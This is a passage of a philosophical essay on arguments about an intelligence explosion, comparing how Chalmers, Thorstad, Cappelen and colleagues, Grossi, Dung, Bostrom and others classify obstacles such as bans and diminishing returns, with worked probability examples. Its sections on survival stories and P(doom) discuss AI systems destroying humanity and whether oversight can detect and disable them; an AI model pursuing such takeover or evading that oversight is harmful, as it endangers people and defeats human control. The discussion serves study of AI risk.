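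One can also estimate the chance of building such AI by ignoring most of history and considering only how long people have been trying, how much effort they have invested and whether they have succeeded. Someone who knew nothing about astronomy could similarly estimate the chance of a sunrise tomorrow by counting past sunrises. A report that Karnofsky cites uses this method, and its best guess is a 20% chance by 2100. He concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. The estimate is from 2021 and deliberately leaves out the details of AI progress, so it is a starting point and not a current forecast.

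The two priors differ by a factor of at least 200, partly because they answer different questions. A claim about the most important century in history sounds wild in a way that a claim about when a young research field will reach its goal does not. Neither prior helps much with Thorstad's objection, because he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that they would then improve rapidly for many generations.

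There are precedents both for and against sustained acceleration. Thorstad mentions world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Karnofsky observes that growth in the world economy has mostly accelerated over the long run, although it has been fairly steady for the last 200 years. Whether sustained acceleration in machine intelligence seems extraordinary depends on which precedent one takes as the model.

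It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Thorstad's five reasons for scepticism include the extraordinary nature of the claim, bottlenecks, physical constraints and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the claim has a low prior because fast growth usually runs into obstacles like the last three, citing that general pattern again should not lower the probability further, although new evidence that AI research in particular is running into those obstacles should lower it.

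### Can either side win by default?

A court has to reach a verdict, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Nobody has to reach a verdict on superintelligence, so one can give it a probability of, say, 30% and wait for more evidence.

If Thorstad is right that Chalmers has not adequately supported the proportionality thesis, then Chalmers has not given enough reason to believe premise 3, but it doesn't follow that premise 3 is false. Thorstad himself says that his reasons for scepticism do not make the singularity physically impossible. Someone who predicts that there will never be AI++ is also making a forecast and has to support it.

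Chalmers has a burden of proof too. The proportionality thesis is an ordinary premise of his argument, so it would need support even if no critic had mentioned diminishing returns. The commentators' silence about the thesis is not evidence for it.

Some of the disagreement may be about how much proof to require. Under the weakest of the standards Gordon and colleagues define, a "scintilla of evidence", a statement is acceptable if there is at least one argument for it whose premises hold, whatever the arguments against it. Both a statement and its negation can meet this standard. Their strictest standard also requires that there be no such argument against the statement, so sometimes neither the statement nor its negation is acceptable.

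Chalmers claims "at least a prima facie case" that some interesting capacities will explode if there are no defeaters. Thorstad demands much more than this modest standard, so Chalmers could have met his own standard and still failed Thorstad's. But if Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example succeeds, that example doesn't provide even a prima facie case.

### A worked example

Suppose that only three things could prevent AI++, and that it will arrive in time if none of them happens. There is a 30% chance that returns diminish too steeply, a 20% chance that a resource limit stops progress and a 40% chance of an effective and lasting ban. These numbers are invented. If the obstacles are independent, so that none makes another more or less likely, the chance of AI++ is

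0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336

Steeply diminishing returns would make premise 3 false, and the ban would be a defeater. The resource limit could make the premise false or be a defeater, depending on its cause.

| | Resource limit as a defeater | Resource limit as a denied premise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hedged conclusion is true | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Probability that no defeater occurs | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.60 |
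| Probability of AI++ | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Moving the resource limit from one column to the other changes the probability of the hedged conclusion by 14 percentage points but leaves the probability of AI++ unchanged. If we also counted diminishing returns as a defeater, the hedged conclusion would be certain, which is the near-trivial result that Chalmers's definition prevents.

Anyone who cites the hedged conclusion as a forecast leaves out the middle row of the table. A newspaper that reported a 70% chance of superintelligence would give more than twice the correct figure and make an unlikely event look likely. Turning the hedged conclusion into a forecast requires estimating how likely the defeaters are, and the arguments for the premises don't help with that.

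The example also raises a problem for Chalmers's demand that opponents say where the case fails. A critic who accepts these numbers thinks there is a 66.4% chance that AI++ will not arrive. Yet she thinks that each obstacle, taken alone, probably won't occur, so she can't say which one will stop it. Her position is reasonable, and she can meet the demand by giving a probability for each obstacle and explaining why she chose it.

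If the resource limit is a defeater, someone who rejects the hedged conclusion has fewer options, because only diminishing returns could make that conclusion false in this example. The critic would then have to argue that the probability of steeply diminishing returns is above 30%, and evidence about bans would be irrelevant.

### When one obstacle affects another

Real obstacles are unlikely to be independent. For example, governments might ban AI research only if rapid progress frightened them. Suppose the overall chance of a ban is still 40%, but a ban never happens if returns diminish steeply, because there is then little to fear. The chance that one of these two obstacles occurs is then 70%, so the chance of neither is 30%. If the resource limit remains independent, the chance of AI++ is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, instead of 0.336.

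Resource limits and diminishing returns might instead occur together, because a laboratory whose gains are shrinking needs more and more chips for each improvement. Suppose resources run out only in cases where returns diminish steeply anyway. The shortage then never stops a chain of improvements that would otherwise have succeeded, so the chance of AI++ is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if the ban is independent. The hedged conclusion has a probability of 0.70 whether we classify the resource limit as a defeater or as a reason to deny a premise.

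With the same three percentages, the chance of AI++ could be as low as 10% if no two of the obstacles can occur together, or as high as 60% if diminishing returns and resource limits occur only when there is also a ban. A forecaster therefore has to say how the obstacles are related, as well as how likely each one is.

Correlation also makes "absent defeaters" ambiguous. In the earlier example of the frightened governments, we can count the resource limit as a defeater. If everybody were willing and well supplied, and nothing else changed, the chance of AI++ would be 70%, because only diminishing returns could stop it. This is the hypothetical we consider in the capacity test.

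But suppose we learn that there will be no ban and no shortage. The absence of a ban is a sign that progress may not have been alarming, so it makes diminishing returns more likely. The chance of AI++ is then 0.24 / 0.48, or 50%. If the obstacles are independent, both questions have the same answer, 70%, so the difference between them is easy to overlook.

### Is the conclusion too weak to matter?

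Thorstad thinks the claim is extraordinary, but when Chalmers made a version of it, Robin Hanson complained in a blog post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, that Chalmers "didn't say much beyond what we should have already known". Hanson thinks the ability of a whole civilization is what matters, and that for many mental tasks we are already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond mice. If growth continues to speed up, he thinks we should expect another such increase within a few centuries, whether or not Good's argument is sound.

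An increase that once took 100,000 years would then have to happen hundreds of times as fast. Chalmers relied on the time clause in his reply to Hanson, and said Hanson gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

This is a little unfair, because Hanson did point to earlier speed-ups. The human population doubled roughly every 100,000 years when people foraged and every thousand years once they farmed, and the world economy has recently doubled about every fifteen years. Two past speed-ups are some evidence, though weak, for a third.

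If Hanson is right, the conclusion has further support that doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers would then have less to prove, but his premises would still matter, because we can't infer from past economic growth whether machines will design their own successors or how soon one generation would follow another.

Hanson and Thorstad are also judging different claims. Hanson's is about the total ability of a civilization over several centuries, while the one Thorstad attacks is about machines that rapidly improve themselves. A reader can consistently think that the first needs little argument and the second needs a great deal.

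A claim can be worth studying even if nobody has come close to proving it. In 2012, two commentators said it was a bad idea to think or talk much about the singularity because other problems were more important. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He admitted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said we can't judge whether it would without doing a good deal of it first.

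His 1% is the chance that a singularity will actually happen, so the hedged conclusion alone can't establish it. If the hedged conclusion had a 70% chance of being true and defeaters had an independent 99% chance of occurring, the chance of a singularity would be only 0.7%. In the worked example it is 33.6%, far above the 1% he needs. Thorstad's low credence might be above 1% too. He could then reject the forecast and still agree that a hundred people should study the question.

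Other decisions require much better evidence. Thorstad discusses people who hope to have their brains preserved until machines can upload their minds. Some might consider doing this while still alive, hoping for a better-preserved brain, but the scanning or freezing would kill them. A 1% chance of a singularity may justify paying a hundred researchers, but it is a very poor reason for a healthy person to undergo a fatal procedure.

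## Do other versions of the argument sort the same objections differently?

Chalmers can set aside the possibility of a ban because his conclusion makes an exception for it. Most other writers on very capable AI make no such exception, and they group the obstacles differently because their conclusions differ. The same ban can therefore refute one argument, delay the event predicted in another, and have no effect on a third.

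### A premise without a hedge

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. Destroying humanity includes killing everyone, causing a drastic and lasting fall in population, or leaving people unable to make meaningful choices. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

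Cappelen and colleagues then describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises is false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** we can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us.

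Either plateau makes premise 1 false. So a ban, which Chalmers could grant without giving up anything, counts against Cappelen and colleagues' argument as much as a law of nature would. They therefore have to argue that a lasting ban is unlikely, because there is no global agreement that AI threatens our existence, governments and companies have a lot to gain from AI, and developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone. They also point out that although nuclear accidents held back reactor construction, no such lesson has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years.

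In other respects their premise 1 is easier to defend than Chalmers's premises. It doesn't require superintelligence, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough. If returns diminished so steeply that no machine ever got far beyond us, Chalmers's premise 3 would be false, but their premise 1 could still be true. Their premise also allows a few thousand years where Chalmers allows decades, so a chain of improvements that takes 490 years is too slow only for Chalmers.

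They leave some borderline cases for the reader to classify. For example, if AI research stalls because nobody funds it and the field's norms discourage it, one could call that either a technical or a cultural plateau. As with Chalmers's categories, moving a case from one plateau to the other doesn't change the overall forecast, as long as one then re-estimates the chance of each plateau.

The label matters more for their practical advice. They think a technical plateau would require very little of us, whereas people who hope for a cultural plateau should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Investors can change their minds, so it would be a mistake to classify a plateau caused by a lack of funding as technical and then relax.

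Some obstacles don't fit either plateau. A war might permanently destroy the world's computer industry but leave plenty of survivors, which would make premise 1 false without any scientific barrier or ban. Salib's machines, which decline to improve themselves, are also hard to place. Cappelen and colleagues put them under cultural plateau by imagining that the machines persuade humanity to ban the research, but the machines could simply refuse without any ban.

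### From stories to a probability

Write T, C, A and O for the four stories in the order above, and ¬ for "not". The chance that AI destroys humanity, often called P(doom), is then

P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A)

Each factor is the chance that one story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If all four factors are 50%, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If they are all 90%, P(doom) is about 66%, and if they are all 10%, it is 0.01%.

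Small disagreements about the stories therefore produce large differences in P(doom). The pessimist in this example thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, and gets a P(doom) 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues say the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, but the two chances are 99.99% and 34%, so the ratio is about three. They also report a P(doom) between 24% and 81% for someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

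They conclude that a P(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. For example, someone who is 80% confident of a plateau must also give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working if no plateau occurs, just to bring the risk down to 5%.

This calculation is only possible because premise 1 has no hedge. One could defend a hedged version, such as "absent a ban, AI systems will become extremely powerful", without estimating the chance of a ban, but could not calculate P(doom) from it.

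### What the critics say about the calculation

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but thinks that 6.25% is too low even for someone who has no idea how likely each story is. Oversight methods that use aligned AI to supervise other AI are useless if alignment has already failed. If half of the chance of oversight depends on such methods, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, and P(doom) rises to 9.4%, an increase of half, although Grossi gives it as roughly a third. Grossi then counts a ban as a third, crude method of oversight that is also unavailable by the time oversight is needed, which raises P(doom) to 10.4%.

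I think this is a good warning, but it doesn't correct the formula. The last factor is already the probability that oversight fails *given* that alignment has failed, so someone who has considered that question and answered 50% has nothing to revise. The mistake is to use an estimate of how well oversight works in general. Grossi's own figures also depend on how many kinds of oversight one distinguishes, which is a well-known problem with assigning equal probability to each possibility.

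Grossi also argues that a failed ban could make oversight less likely to succeed. After a warning shot, governments might cut funding for AI research, and someone might still build a powerful AI, mostly by letting it improve itself. Our methods of control would then be out of date. Suppose a technical plateau and alignment each have a 50% chance, while oversight has a 50% chance if nobody attempts a ban but only 30% after a failed attempt.

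| | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a ban | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% |
| An attempt with a 50% chance of success | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 8.75% |
| An attempt with a 20% chance of success | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14% |

With these invented numbers, a promising attempt at a ban makes us safer and a weak one makes us less safe. One can easily miss this by asking only whether a ban succeeds, or by using Chalmers's scheme, in which a ban that collapses after ten years is merely a delay.

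In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Dung objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might keep one another from destroying humanity. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimate of P(doom) too high, so Dung regards it as an upper bound. Arguments that describe particular ways for AI to destroy us give a lower bound, because they may leave out other ways. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

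Grossi argues that nobody can put a number on "some other survival story", a catch-all one might add to complete the list. If this extra story has a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to about 3.1%, but if it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, P(doom) falls to about 0.4%. Dung similarly argues that logically including a scenario in a category doesn't help if nobody thought of that scenario when estimating the category's probability.

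In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but if he stays away, the reason will probably be on it. I find the comparison a little too comforting, because we know from experience why people skip parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. The result is also an upper bound only if the probabilities given to the listed stories are right, and Grossi warns that people may set the chance of oversight too high.

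Dung's objection also applies to Chalmers's argument when someone turns that argument into a forecast, but the error is in the opposite direction. A forecaster who multiplies the chances of avoiding each listed obstacle will overestimate the chance of AI++ if the list leaves obstacles out.

The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that a technical plateau would make us safe. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up gradually. Many fairly modest AI systems, spread through government, business and the military, could make society so fragile that an ordinary shock would make it collapse, much as a financial crisis can happen after banks have weakened unnoticed for years.

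Cappelen and colleagues reply that if such systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, they were powerful enough to do so, and there was no technical plateau. This follows from their definition, but it makes a plateau much harder to establish. Proving that no machine can be more intelligent than a human would not be enough, and even proving that no machine can be as intelligent as a human might not be enough. One would also have to prove that weaker machines can't destroy humanity.

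### Assuming obstacles away

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) adopts Chalmers's three kinds of obstacle and agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though he doesn't think it very likely. He then assumes there are no defeaters and considers only limits on intelligence. He also assumes a computer can simulate everything in nature, including the human mind, so objections like Penrose's don't arise.

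Hutter differs from Chalmers more in his conclusions than in his categories. He reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time, which he thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent. He uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond human level, and he thinks there is plenty of room for one because today's computers are so far from the physical limits. A hardware limit can therefore rule out a singularity in his sense without ruling out an intelligence explosion.

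He also distinguishes two ways computing power can grow. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until no better computer is possible. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers until they run out of matter they can reach. Outward growth could continue after inward growth reaches its limit.

Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes that there is "no human ceiling" on AI capability. It finds no fundamental limit that would hold AI at human level, so it treats more capable systems as a serious possibility to prepare for. A ban would not contradict this assumption, because a law is not a fundamental limit. The assumption is also much weaker than a forecast, since people can prepare for more capable systems without believing that they will be built.

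### Speed bumps and recalcitrance

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discuss when human-level AI might arrive and list "speed bumps" that could slow progress towards it. These include the end of Moore's law, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and disinclination, which covers active prevention. The list therefore puts a hardware problem and a ban in the same category. That is sensible when forecasting a date, because a ten-year delay is the same length whether slow chips or a moratorium caused it. But "speed bump" suggests that progress will resume, which may not be true after a collapse or under a well-enforced ban. The list also covers only obstacles before human-level AI, so even a complete version would not show whether gains shrink afterwards.

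Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) begins at that later point, by asking how long a human-level machine would take to become superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his model as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system's intelligence, and recalcitrance is how hard that intelligence is to improve. Diminishing returns are a rise in recalcitrance. But the guide also mentions that restrictive regulation might raise the recalcitrance of brain emulation, one of the routes to greater intelligence. Recalcitrance can therefore reflect both a fact about the problem and a decision by lawmakers.

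Suppose optimization power is 100 and recalcitrance is 10, so that intelligence rises by 10 units a year. The rate falls to 1 if the remaining problems are ten times as hard, if new rules make every experiment ten times as laborious, or if a partial ban removes nine-tenths of the effort. Because the rate is the same in all three cases, telling them apart requires asking what would happen if the lawmakers changed their minds, as in the capacity test.

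If machines do all the research, optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, so the outcome depends, as in Ord's model, on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. At a starting rate of 10% a year, a hundredfold increase then takes 990 years, compared with 46 under exponential growth.

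Bostrom calls a transition "slow" if it takes decades or centuries. A slow transition can therefore fall on either side of Chalmers's deadline, since premise 3 is true if the transition takes 40 years and false if it takes 400. Bostrom thinks a faster transition, taking between minutes and years, is more likely.

He also emphasizes the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how weak the feedback can be before then. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time on the next improvement. Similarly, a human-level AI that contributed only a small part of the research would barely speed it up. This obstacle is easy to overlook in Chalmers's argument, where each machine in the chain creates the next one.

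### Chalmers's broader category

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers himself groups impossibility and unwillingness together as "sim blockers". He argues that if nothing blocks the creation of many simulated beings like us, most beings like us are simulated, and so we probably are too. The blockers include that such simulations can't exist, that they would need too much computing power, that civilizations die out before they can run them, and that civilizations choose not to.

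He avoided this kind of broad exception in 2010 because it would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. It does less harm here because the argument has a further step. The claim that there will be many simulated beings unless something blocks them may be close to trivial, but he still has to argue from "most beings like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated", which is not trivial. The singularity argument has no such step after the claim that there will be AI++.

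### The schemes compared

In the table, "hardware limit" means a physical limit that nobody could get around, and the last row concerns simulated beings instead of superintelligence.

| Scheme | No human-level AI is possible | Diminishing returns | Hardware limit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers (2010) | Premise 1 is false | Premise 3 is false if gains stop short of AI++ or come too slowly | A premise is false if the limit is low enough | Defeater |
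| Cappelen and colleagues | Technical plateau, unless weaker AI is dangerous enough | Technical plateau only if progress stops before AI can threaten humanity | Same as for diminishing returns | Cultural plateau, so premise 1 is false |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | More than a speed bump | Speed bump | Speed bump | Speed bump |
| Hutter | Excluded by assumption | Structural obstacle | Rules out a singularity, but not necessarily an explosion | Defeater, assumed absent |
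| Bostrom | Outside the model | Rising recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance | Higher recalcitrance or less optimization power |
| Google DeepMind | Outside this assumption | Contradict the assumption if they hold AI at human level | Same as for diminishing returns | Doesn't contradict the assumption |
| Sim blockers | Sim blocker | Irrelevant above human level | Sim blocker if too little computing power is available | Sim blocker |

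A difference is only one of labelling if an author could adopt someone else's labels without changing the conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues could call a cultural plateau a "defeater", but they would still have to argue that a ban is unlikely, because premise 1 would still be that AI systems *will* become extremely powerful. Bostrom could split recalcitrance into a technical part and a legal part and still predict the same rate of growth. Cappelen and colleagues describe their four stories as a useful way to divide up the possible futures, not as the uniquely correct one.

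The last column of the table shows a difference in substance as well as in labels. Proof that a permanent ban is coming would refute premise 1 of *AI Survival Stories* but would not contradict Chalmers's conclusion, because his conclusion is qualified by the words "absent defeaters".

No hedge would remove the differences in the column on diminishing returns. Suppose machines become ten times as intelligent as the most intelligent human and then stop improving, because nobody can design anything better. Chalmers's premise 3 is false if AI++ requires a hundredfold increase. DeepMind's assumption is correct, since AI has passed human level, and premise 1 of *AI Survival Stories* is very probably true. The authors don't disagree about anything in this example, but their claims concern different levels of capability.

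Evidence about diminishing returns therefore doesn't automatically carry over from one argument to another. A proof that progress must stop at ten times human intelligence would be a decisive objection to Chalmers's argument, but it would barely reassure someone who worries about extremely powerful AI for the reasons in *AI Survival Stories*.
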